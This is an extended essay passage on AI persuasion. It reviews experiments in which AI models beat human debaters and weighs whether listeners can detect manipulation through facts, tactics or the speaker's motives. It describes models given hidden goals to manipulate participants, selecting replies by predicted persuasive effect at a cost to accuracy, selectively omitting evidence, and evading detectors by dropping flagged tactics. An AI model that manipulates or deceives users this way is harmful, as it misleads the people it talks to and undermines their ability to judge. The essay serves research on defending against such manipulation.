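To test whether the AI's advantage came from tricks that people could learn, Hackenburg and colleagues invited 43 of the debaters back for coaching. The debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and see what the AI would have written at any point. After two four-hour sessions, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims. Their effect on listeners rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

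In the first experiment, the debaters averaged 54 words a message and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

The handicap also cut the number of fact-checkable claims the AI made per conversation (its claim density) from about 37 to about 12. Listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well they felt the AI understood them fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, average claim density predicted persuasive effect very closely (R² = 0.89, where 1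 is a perfect fit), and better than the number of accurate claims did.

This suggests that the AI argues about as well as a good debater and says far more in the same time. It does not prove that the number of claims is what persuades people, because slower, shorter messages also gave listeners more time to think and less to read, and the close fit is a correlation between 13 averages. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that appeals to a particular listener, or listeners may treat the list's length as a sign of a strong case. The last would worry Alice most, because she would be responding to how many studies Bob's AI had cited rather than to what they showed.

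Earlier work by an overlapping team also suggested that information matters to persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The format was much the same, with conversations averaging seven turns and nine minutes, but every persuader was an AI. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions, and the information they received about the listener.

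Models told only to be as persuasive as possible had an average effect of 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 for models told to focus on facts and evidence. Some techniques that psychologists have recommended for human campaigners did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. These included moral reframing, which puts a case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences in a sympathetic conversation.

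Training also affected how persuasive the models were. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a second model that predicted how far a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is close to the AI trained on conversions, since it selects replies only by their expected effect on the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues report that this method added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 for openly available models. One small model rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the much larger GPT-4o (August 2024 version). The method added only 0.6 points to models that companies had already trained extensively.

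Model size alone affected persuasiveness less than later training did. Models given ten times as much computing power in their initial training were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o of apparently equal size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after that initial stage.

Personalisation, which many people fear most, added 0.43 points to a baseline of 8.5. The models had the listener's starting opinion and her reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts about her background and politics. This is far less information than years of someone's messages would provide, so the result is better evidence about quick tailoring than about an AI that knows its listener well.

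### The case that the fear is exaggerated

In *Sophistry on steroids?*, the philosopher Robin McKenna (2025) thinks some worries about persuasive AI are overblown. He rejects the prediction, which he attributes to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, that AI will become far more persuasive than people. Political persuasion is hard, and most campaigns achieve little. McKenna also thinks people have evolved to be vigilant, checking messages and speakers before believing them. People may be persuadable only up to a point, whoever or whatever is persuading them, so he thinks it is far from obvious that AI will ever do much better than humans.

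The evidence he had came mostly from GPT-3 and GPT-4, which did about as well as people in several studies. The best systems are now significantly more persuasive than elite debaters, with an effect of 13 points against about 8. The newer data are hard to reconcile with the idea that human persuaders were already close to the limit, at least in typed conversations between strangers. A higher limit may still exist, and the quiz takers who grew wary of Claude showed some of the vigilance that McKenna describes.

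The claim that persuasion fades has held up much better. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants from their first three experiments again, a median of ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment had a second chance to give about four and a half months later, neither persuader's effect was detectable.

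Studies that followed up sooner found that more of the effect remained. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect they measured remained after more than a month. The studies used different questions and models, so their figures can't be combined into a single curve of how the effect fades, but they suggest that most of it disappears within weeks.

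Even a brief effect is enough if Alice votes, signs or donates the same day. Bob's AI can also talk to her again next week. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations sustain an effect or add to it, and they list this as a question for future work. The quiz gives a small reason to think that repetition could work against a persuader, though only if listeners sometimes notice when the persuader is wrong.

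Another objection is that a persuader's skill matters less than the size of its audience. Ben Tappin, who worked on both sets of experiments, argues that the number of people who see a piece of digital content varies far more than how persuasive it is. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues argue that settled opinions and limited attention have long kept campaigns from permanently changing many minds. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI does not obviously remove either obstacle.

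This is a good reason to doubt that chatbots will soon decide elections, but it is less relevant to deliberation. Alice has agreed to hear Bob out, so his AI already has her attention, the hardest thing for a political campaign to get.

Fourteen minutes of someone's attention to a political argument is hard to get outside a paid study, and people who would never sign up for one might react differently. But participants in the 2025 experiments stayed for seven turns on average, even though they could have collected their fee after two. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to real politics, according to Nature Asia (2025). The effects might be smaller among people with other things to do, or larger among people who had no warning.

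McKenna has doubts about how powerful AI persuasion is, but he worries about the quantity of arguments AI systems can produce and who controls those systems. People need time and effort to come up with arguments, while the owners of AI systems can produce them in bulk. Even if no single AI argued better than a person, a few powerful actors could come to dominate what he calls the marketplace of arguments, the stock of arguments that a society draws on when it discusses important questions.

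The experiments make his distinction between quantity and quality less clear, because the AI's advantage within a single conversation also seems to come from saying more. They also weaken his assumption that only actors with considerable resources can build persuasive systems, since a model small enough to run on a laptop was as persuasive as GPT-4o after the right training. However, that training depended on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants, and a propagandist would still have to find an audience.

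### How much stronger a persuader could get

Christiano's Alice fears that within a few years Bob will be able to talk her into almost anything. No result described here comes close to that. The policy experiments measured a shift of about 13 points after one chat with a stranger, and most of it did not last. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. The experiments did not test whether participants could be persuaded to give up their religion, turn against a friend or abandon a principle they had lived by.

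The trends don't clearly point to such a persuader either. The 2025 experiments imply that a model with a hundred times the computing power would gain about 3.2 points on a baseline of 10.6. Better training could add more, as it did for GPT-4o. But persuasion closely tracks the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 10 claims to 20 helps about as much as going from 20 to 40. If the number of claims is what persuades people, an AI that keeps adding them will eventually send more than anyone can read.

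All the persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were strangers to their listeners, but an AI that has an ongoing relationship with its user might be much more persuasive. Messages from someone a person already knows can be unusually effective, and Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, warned that increasingly human-like systems may form such relationships and gain persuasive power from them. An assistant that had helped Alice every day for five years would have her trust as well as her history. Speech might make an AI less persuasive, since a talking AI cannot deliver 300 words in a second, but there is little good evidence on spoken persuasion by AI.

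Premise 1 therefore holds in a modest form. AI systems can move people substantially towards a false answer as well as a true one, and they do it better than skilled humans in the settings that researchers have tried. Whether this would lead a prudent listener to stop trusting strangers depends on how strong the effect is. If a persuader's influence mostly wears off, Alice can protect herself somewhat by waiting a few weeks before she acts on what she heard, though whatever she learned from an honest Bob may fade as well. Waiting would not protect her against a persuader whose influence lasted.

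## What the message itself reveals

The argument's second premise is that Alice cannot tell from Bob's message whether he is informing or manipulating her. If she could, she would not need to wait out his influence. Some psychologists are more hopeful because they think evolution has made people good at this kind of judgment.

### Why people should be hard to fool

People learn most of what they know from one another, which exposes them to other people's mistakes and lies. *Epistemic vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) argues that humans have a set of mental mechanisms that keep communication worthwhile despite this risk. Natural selection should have favoured listeners who avoided both believing everything, which would soon have them serving other people's interests, and believing nothing, which would force them to discover everything themselves.

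*How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) reviews the experimental evidence and concludes that people's mechanisms for evaluating messages work well. Listeners compare a message with what they already believe, examine the arguments for it, and adjust their trust to how competent and well-meaning the source seems. Judging the source requires knowing something about the speaker, but listeners can make the other two checks without that knowledge. If Bob tells Alice that hens barely feel pain, she can ask whether this fits what she knows about hens, whether it fits what he said five minutes ago, and whether his reasons support it.

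Sperber and colleagues say that whether it is worth checking other people's competence depends on how much effort the checking takes and how reliable it is. They regard dishonesty as the bigger problem, since a speaker's interests rarely match the listener's exactly.

A small calculation shows what Alice has to weigh. Let p be the probability that a message is misleading, L what she loses by believing a misleading one, and d the share of misleading messages that a check would catch. Let c be the cost of the check, f the share of sound messages it would wrongly reject, and G what she gains from believing a sound one. Compared with believing everything, checking is worthwhile when

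p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × G.

The left side is the harm she avoids, and the right side is her time and effort plus the value of the good messages she throws away.

A talkative AI raises c. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, while the elite debaters made roughly three before their coaching. If Alice needed three minutes to look up each claim, she could check a debater's claims in under ten minutes, but the AI's would take almost two hours. Checking a few claims at random would probably expose a speaker who lied constantly, but not one who lied once about something important.

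Beth Barnes applies the evolutionary argument to AI in *Risks from AI persuasion*. Our ancestors gained by manipulating others and by resisting manipulation, so she expects few easy ways for an untrusted party to change someone's important actions in a short encounter. Historical evidence seems to support this. MKUltra, the CIA's secret mind-control research programme, had little success, and faked photographs have long existed without doing much harm. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

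Barnes also sees ways around this defence. Personal attention has always been scarce, and an AI companion or assistant could give someone far more of it than any campaigner could. Developers could also give the AI more practice than any human persuader has had. Barnes estimates that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats with people who then report their opinions. Instead of implanting a particular belief in one go, the AI could get the listener to trust it above other sources and to come back before the effect wears off. If an assistant was right whenever Alice could check its claims, she might come to trust it on the ones she couldn't check.

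Barnes's examples also show a gap in the evolutionary argument. Human vigilance evolved in response to human speakers, who think of one reply at a time, and not to a system that drafts a dozen replies and sends the one most likely to persuade.

Even when the speaker is human, a listener's vigilance does not guarantee that most attempts at deception will fail. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's later book, *Not Born Yesterday*, accepts that people are much less gullible than is commonly believed. The reviewer is far less convinced that vigilance makes deception rare and unsuccessful. When people learn to resist crude lies, deceivers may tell more convincing ones.

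### Whether listeners notice false claims

False statements should be the easiest kind of manipulation to catch, since a listener can in principle compare them with the facts. Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well people do this in their 2026 experiments. Software extracted the factual claims from the persuaders' messages and checked them against web searches, while the listeners rated, among other things, whether the persuader had "lied or made things up".

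The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to that rating (r = 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot, and about as strongly with how far listeners changed their minds. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.89 against 0.75).

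The correlation of 0.05 probably understates somewhat how well people detect falsehoods. A listener may think a speaker is mistaken without thinking he is lying, and errors in the automated fact-checking would push the correlation towards zero. But people also rated how much they had learned, a question that doesn't mention lying, and those ratings show no sign that falsehoods aroused suspicion either.

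The AI's long, fast messages may have left people too little time to think. Hackenburg and colleagues considered this, and noted that opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner. But after several months the AI's effect had kept 14% of its original size, compared with 5% for the human persuaders', so haste may not be the whole explanation. People may have thought about the claims as carefully as they usually do and still been unable to tell which were true, because they knew little about the subject.

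If listeners do not penalise falsehood, a persuader has little reason to avoid it. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to rate 466,769 claims for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84). Of the claims, 81% scored above 50 and were counted as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

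| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's newer training of GPT-4o (March 2025 version against August 2024) | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Sending the reply with the highest predicted effect (openly available models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on transcripts of earlier successful conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
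| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

The most persuasive prompt, which told models to concentrate on facts and evidence, also made their claims less accurate. With that prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

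Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that, under the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. The number of false claims per conversation therefore rises from about one to between six and seven, although the number of accurate claims also rises, from about five to between 15 and 16.

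The false claims don't seem to make the messages more persuasive. Llama became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up, and conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive after adjusting for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making more claims. But the Llama test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. We can learn little from it about how persuasive a carefully chosen lie at the centre of an argument would be.

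### Is persuasion by facts good news?

In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford (2025) takes the 2025 results as good news for human rationality. In his view, they show that AI systems persuade as people do, by giving evidence and making arguments, and have no magic words that unlock people's minds. He also takes them to show that facts work better than the psychological tricks that researchers have studied for decades.

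Stafford discusses the accuracy results in a side note. He compares the models' output to bullshit in the philosophical sense, which is speech produced without regard for its truth. But he expects the problem to correct itself. Participants gave the models the benefit of the doubt, and he argues that if models start to spread lies, people will trust them less and the models will become less persuasive. He points out that books have been able to contain lies for thousands of years, and societies have developed ways to cope. He adds that anyone an AI persuades in one direction will probably also hear from the other side.

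If false claims persuade no better than true ones, an honest speaker is at no disadvantage, and a developer could require its model to be accurate without making it less persuasive.

People can withdraw their trust from a lying model only if somebody finds out that it lied, and the listeners in the 2026 experiments mostly didn't. A journalist might find out for them by testing a popular chatbot and publishing the results, much as a reviewer exposes a dishonest book. But thousands of readers see the same book, while Bob's AI can tell Alice something that it tells nobody else, and no reviewer will see it. If people lost trust in AI generally, they would also discount accurate systems.

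Stafford's conclusion also depends on a stronger sense of "facts" than the one used in these experiments. The researchers counted checkable statements, whether or not they were true. Listeners who respond to the number of such statements are responding to what looks like evidence, even if the statements are false.

### Looking for tactics instead of lies

Alice might do better to ignore the facts and watch for manipulative tactics, such as attempts to frighten her or make her feel guilty. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to count these tactics in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between two fictitious investment funds or a choice between two fictitious food supplements.

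Roughly a third of the participants read a set of cards that favoured one option. The rest exchanged at least five messages with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. For half of these people, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. For the other half, they gave it no tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants stated their views again and could act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus for what they believed was a real donation.

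The researchers looked for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making the person doubt her surroundings
- making her doubt her own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

A second language model read the transcripts and marked each reply that contained any of these tactics. The team had compared its judgments with 5,401 human annotations, all from conversations about policy, so they counted tactics only in those conversations. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the first model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal.

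The version of the model instructed to manipulate gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other version, but in the policy studies the two did not differ significantly on any measure of changed beliefs or behaviour. In the other studies, the instruction led more people to strengthen a belief about the investments and more people to reverse their choice of supplement. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative tactics does not consistently predict whether manipulation succeeds.

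People were less likely to move toward the model's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it maligned others or made the listener doubt their surroundings. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the model may have used guilt because a listener was already resisting. They also did not correct for the number of relationships they tested. The studies measured movement toward the model's view and, for ethical reasons, could not cause real harm, so they cannot show which tactics are harmful.

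Alice can't conclude from a low count that a speaker is honest. The model that wasn't instructed to manipulate also had a hidden goal, yet more than nine in ten of its replies contained none of the eight tactics.

### An interface that shows the tactics

Warnings can still protect people in the right conditions. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat interface called DISARM that shows users when an AI is manipulating them. After the AI's third reply, users see a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. The interface then labels replies that use a manipulative tactic with the type of pressure: emotional, cognitive or social. A user who opens a labelled reply sees the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, how it may be influencing her, and the hidden aim it may serve.

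In the experiment, 488 Americans asked an AI for advice on a topic they were fairly unsure about. The AI was secretly trying to lead them towards a harmful belief. For instance, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. After seven to ten messages, people without DISARM had moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale. People with DISARM had moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. They also trusted the AI's intentions much less.

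This is a large effect, but DISARM took its tags from the AI's plans rather than from the replies themselves. The AI had to plan each reply before writing it, including which tactic to use and why. Smith and colleagues had first tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them tagged the same 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with scores between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A language model doing the same job hardly agreed with them at all (0.01 to 0.11), so the team abandoned that approach. The two researchers often disagreed about which tactics a given reply used even though, unlike Alice, they knew that the AI was manipulative and had a list of its tactics.

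The experiment is also limited because every participant talked to a manipulative AI, so distrusting it was always correct. A notice that made people suspicious of any chatbot would have worked just as well in this experiment. To test whether DISARM helps people tell good advice from bad, researchers would have to give some participants an honest adviser, preferably with a few mistaken tags. The tags also revealed the AI's hidden aim, and knowing the aim may have helped participants more than knowing the tactics. The study tested both together, so it can't separate their effects.

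Smith and colleagues classified 1,927 messages from people who had DISARM's warning on their screens. About 40% of the messages showed no resistance. Users disputed what the AI had said in 28% and challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. Asking for sources or proof would have helped them most in judging whether a claim was true, but they did so in only 21 messages, about 1%.

### The slant that no detector can flag

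Suppose Alice has a reliable detector of both falsehoods and tactics, and she runs it on the message from Bob's AI about farm animals. The twelve studies are real and accurately summarized. The message is calm and contains nothing meant to frighten or hurry her. The detector finds nothing, because Bob has slanted the message by leaving out the other 988 studies. An interface like DISARM can't flag this omission because it works by highlighting the phrase in which a tactic appears.

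In their experiment, Akbulut and colleagues chose even the comparison cards to favour one option. The eight tactics did not include one-sided selection, so a set of cards could be thoroughly slanted and contain none of those tactics.

To detect the slant, Alice would need to know the rest of the literature. A tool could search it for her, but checking the message against outside evidence takes far more work than examining the message alone. The tool would also have to select studies fairly.

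Detectors will also mistake some sincere messages for manipulation. A doctor who tells a patient that untreated high blood pressure could cause a stroke is appealing to fear, but she may be sincere. A surgeon who says that an operation cannot wait may be right. A listener who treats every frightening or urgent message as manipulation will ignore some people who are trying to help.

Widespread use of detectors would also change what manipulators write. In the policy studies, a model that used tactics in 9% of its replies did about as well as one that used them in 30%, so Bob could have his AI drop the tactics that detectors look for and lose very little. Detectors would still make conversations more pleasant, and they might protect people who are especially vulnerable to guilt or fear. But Alice could infer less and less about Bob's motives from a clean result.

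So Premise 2 is close to true in the cases that matter most to her. She can catch a contradiction, a bad inference or a false claim about something she knows well. On an unfamiliar subject, she cannot tell from the words alone whether Bob's claims are true, and on any subject she cannot tell from them how he chose those claims.

### Refusing to be moved

If Alice cannot tell good arguments from bad ones, she can decide not to let either kind persuade her. Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, defended a version of this policy in a 2013 essay, *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he thought Immanuel Velikovsky's rewritten chronology of the ancient world was obviously right, until he read Velikovsky's critics and thought the same of them. Replies to the critics then convinced him that Velikovsky was right after all. He stopped going back and forth after reading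 other fringe historians, who were nearly as convincing and all contradicted one another.

Alexander concluded that in this field, his feeling of being convinced was no evidence that an argument was true. He stopped trying to judge such arguments and accepted the mainstream view. If someone now shows him a brilliant case for a new history of the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but won't change his mind.

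This may sound like stubbornness, but probability theory supports it. The odds Alice should give a claim after hearing an argument are her earlier odds multiplied by this ratio:

(chance that the argument would convince her if the claim were true) ÷ (chance that it would convince her if the claim were false).

If a skilled persuader could convince a listener 80% of the time whether a claim was true or false, the ratio of the two rates would be 1, and being convinced should not change her odds that the claim is true. If false claims convinced her only 40% of the time, the ratio would be 2, and a claim she had thought as likely as not would become twice as likely to be true as false. Being convinced is evidence only to the extent that true claims convince her more often than false ones, and a very persuasive speaker can bring the ratio close to 1 by making everything convincing.

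In the quiz from *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Claude was as likely to argue for a wrong answer as for a right one. The people who talked to it averaged about 68.8% correct, while people working alone got 70.2%, so the listeners would have done at least as well by ignoring Claude.

That result depends on how many speakers are misleading. On the same figures, listening improves accuracy once Claude argues for the right answer more than about 55% of the time. If it did so three times out of four, listeners would average 75.6% accuracy, more than five points higher than people who refused to listen. The exact numbers come from trivia questions and forecasts and won't carry over to farm animals or tax policy, but the same trade-off will apply there.

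Refusing to be persuaded has drawbacks that a quiz does not show. It protects whatever Alice believed first, including anything an earlier manipulator taught her. According to *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), vigilance already leads people to reject messages that clash with their beliefs. A rule against being persuaded would give them a respectable reason to do so more often. Alice may also apply the rule unevenly, calling an argument uncheckable mainly when she dislikes its conclusion.

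Alexander's policy works best where there is a mainstream view that deserves trust. Historians have studied the Bronze Age for generations, and an amateur is wise to defer to them. Alice has no comparable body of experts to tell her how much a hen's suffering should count. Even in history, the mainstream view improves only because some people let new arguments change their minds. Alexander accepts this, and he limits his refusal mostly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, trusting his reasoning elsewhere.

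In Alice's case, caution mainly harms the honest Bob. He has read all thousand studies, reached the correct conclusion, and explained it as clearly as anyone could. She agrees that his argument sounds convincing but does not change her mind, just as she would not have for the dishonest Bob. Whether that is prudent depends on how likely Bob is to be honest, which she will have to learn from something other than his argument.

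## What the speaker's motives reveal

Since Alice cannot judge Bob's honesty from his reasoning, she might judge it from what she knows about him. People do this all the time when they discount a salesman's praise of his own product but take a friend's warning about it seriously. The argument's third premise is that knowing Bob's motives will not help her enough. Economists have worked out how much a listener can learn from someone whose interests differ from hers, and psychologists have tested whether people allow for motives as the theory recommends.

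### What three favourable facts are worth

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. He can say only true things, but he can leave facts out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. Each remark like this is real evidence, so it seems the buyer must raise her estimate of the chance of a diamond each time. But then an arguer with enough true remarks to choose from could make her believe anything.

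Yudkowsky answers that the buyer should consider how the arguer came to make a remark as well as whether it is true. Suppose a coin lands on one side two thirds of the time, but nobody knows which side. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If he picked those three flips in advance, the chance that the coin favours heads is 89%. If he was listing every head he saw, the other seven flips were tails, and that chance is 6%.

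Suppose Alice thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and ten independent facts bear on it. Each fact favours the claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. Bob knows all ten facts and shows her three that favour it.

Suppose Alice thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and Bob knows ten facts that bear on it. Each fact independently has a 60% chance of being favourable to the claim if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Bob shows Alice three facts, all favourable. If he drew them at random, the probability of this is 0.6³ = 0.216 if the claim is true and 0.4³ = 0.064 if it is false, so her belief in the claim should rise to 0.216 ÷ (0.216 + 0.064), or 77%. But Bob may be an advocate who shows three favourable facts whenever he has them. At least three of the ten facts will be favourable 98.8% of the time if the claim is true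 and 83.3% of the time if it is false. Alice would probably have seen the same message either way, so her belief should rise only to 54%.

If she does not know which Bob she is dealing with, she has to average these chances, giving more weight to the Bob she thinks more likely.

| What Alice thinks of Bob beforehand | Chance of this message if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Her belief in the claim afterwards |
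|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that he drew at random | 21.6% | 6.4% | 77% |
| 90% sure that he drew at random | 29.3% | 14.1% | 68% |
| 50% sure that he drew at random | 60.2% | 44.8% | 57% |
| Certain that he is an advocate | 98.8% | 83.3% | 54% |

Even a little suspicion can greatly reduce the weight Alice gives the facts. Statisticians often measure the weight of evidence by the logarithm of the ratio between the two chances, because the weights of independent facts then add up. On that scale, a 10% suspicion makes Alice discard about 40% of the weight she would have given the three facts from a speaker she trusted completely, and a 50% suspicion makes her discard about three quarters. She is right to apply these trust discounts given what she knows.

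The message also changes Alice's opinion of Bob. Averaged over the cases where the claim is true and where it is false, a random draw produces three favourable facts 14% of the time, while an advocate can produce them 91% of the time. If Alice began 50% sure that Bob drew at random, she should end up only 13% sure, which is 0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.91). This is unfair to an honest speaker whose evidence happens to be one-sided, perhaps because the claim is true, since his message looks the same as an advocate's.

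AI makes this worse by giving advocates more evidence to choose from. An advocate with twenty facts instead of ten would almost always have three favourable ones, so showing them should barely move Alice from 50%. Bob's AI can choose from a thousand studies.

Alice can sometimes learn more from where an advocate stops. In a comment on his essay, Yudkowsky wrote that the buyer's belief should rise while the clever arguer is talking and drop sharply when he finishes, since she then knows he has nothing to add. If Bob intends to show Alice every favourable fact he has, her belief should be 54% after the third fact. If he then stops, she can infer that the other seven are unfavourable, and her belief should fall to 16%. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* uses similar reasoning to defend people who become surer of their own view after hearing a poor case against it, since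 they may be correctly inferring that a motivated opponent had nothing better. But this works only if Alice has some idea how many good facts an advocate should be able to find, and an AI that never runs out of things to say gives her no clear stopping point.

Yudkowsky also warns against using this reasoning to dismiss any evidence one dislikes. A person who gets annoyed by an opposing argument usually knows the debate already, including her own side's best points. She has no reason to think her side has more evidence she hasn't seen, so a new fact from the other side should still count against her view.

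### When talk costs nothing

Bob could not lie about the ten facts, but he will often offer Alice a judgment that she can't check, such as how strong the evidence is overall. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no direct penalty for the speaker and that the listener cannot verify. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's can tell her only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The ranges become narrower, and so more informative, as their interests move closer together.

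In the standard example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only Bob knows it. Alice wants her estimate to be as accurate as possible, while Bob wants it to be 0.1 too high. Each loses the square of the distance between Alice's estimate and the one they want. If Alice took Bob's word, he would report the truth plus 0.1. She would learn to subtract 0.1, he would add more, and exact numbers would soon mean nothing.

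Bob can still tell Alice honestly whether the truth is below or above 0.3. If he says "below", her best estimate is the middle of that range, 0.15, and if he says "above", it is 0.65. When the truth is exactly 0.3, Bob would like her to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates. When the truth is lower, he prefers her to believe 0.15, and when it is higher, he prefers 0.65. So he has no reason to lie about which side of 0.3 the truth is on, and Alice has no reason to doubt him. If they divided the range any more finely, he would have a reason to lie.

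In general, if Bob wants Alice's estimate to be too high by b, he can convey N ranges only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. He can convey up to seven with a bias of 0.01, but nothing with a bias of 0.25 or more. Even if the truth were close to 0, he would then want her to believe something over 0.25. That is closer to 0.5, which is about what she would estimate if he said "high", than to 0. He would therefore say "high" whatever the truth was, and Alice would learn to ignore him.

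Bob also loses in this example. He would do better on average if he could prove that he always told the truth, because the listener's estimates would then at least depend on the facts. A reputation for honesty would therefore benefit even a self-interested speaker.

In this model, a listener learns no more from an eloquent speaker than from a dull one with the same interests. But she has to know those interests, and the model assumes that she knows Bob's bias exactly. If an unfamiliar AI starts arguing with her online, she may not know whom it works for or even which way its principal wants to push her.

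### When the speaker can hide facts but not fake them

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom started in separate papers in 1981. They studied speakers who can withhold facts but cannot lie about them, and reached nearly the opposite result, that a listener who thinks carefully can get a self-interested speaker to reveal everything.

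Suppose Bob is selling a treatment and has a test result for it, which is equally likely to be any score from 0 to 100. He can show Alice the result or hide it, but he can't forge it. If Alice assumed an average score of 50 whenever he kept quiet, he would show her any result above 50. Silence would then mean a score below 50, or 25 on average, so he would show her anything above 25 as well. The same reasoning lowers the cutoff to 12.5, and so on toward 0. In the end, he hides only a score of 0, and Alice is right to assume that score when he keeps quiet.

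This stops working if Bob might have no result to show. Suppose there is a 50% chance that he never ran a test. His silence could then be innocent, and Alice's best estimate when he says nothing is about 41. Bob can safely hide any result lower than that. Even if the chance is only 10%, he can hide anything below about 24.

Alice doesn't know what Bob's AI found besides the twelve studies. She might also not know which conclusion Bob wants her to reach, in which case she can't tell which omissions suggest that he is hiding unfavorable evidence.

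Capable AI systems might sometimes help here, because a system that can search the literature in minutes can less plausibly claim to have missed an inconvenient study than a busy person can. If Alice asks Bob's AI for the strongest published evidence against its position and gets nothing useful, she can reasonably hold that against Bob. This doesn't work for evidence in Bob's private records, which nobody else can search. And if the AI gives her a weak study and calls it the strongest, she will notice only if she knows the literature.

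### What makes good motives believable

Both models start from what Alice knows about Bob's motives. He will tell her they are good, so she needs signs that a manipulator would find hard to fake. People have traditionally relied on a speaker's reputation, what he would lose by being wrong, and his willingness to say things that hurt his own case. But an operator can now create thousands of AI speakers, give each a name and a history, and delete them when they are no longer useful.

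#### Reputation

Bob's reputation keeps him honest if he expects to lose more from damaging it than he gains by lying. Suppose a lie would earn him £1,000 and Alice has a 10% chance of catching him. He will tell the truth only if his reputation is worth more than £10,000 to him. If he speaks through an AI identity he can replace for £5, being caught costs him almost nothing.

Listeners could respond by giving new identities little trust until they have earned it. A good reputation would then be worth keeping because it would take time to replace. But this penalises honest newcomers, and it does less to stop AI systems than it did to stop human swindlers. A swindler has to spend years of his own life building trust, while a single operator could run a thousand helpful, accurate AI identities at once and wait until each had a good opportunity to deceive.

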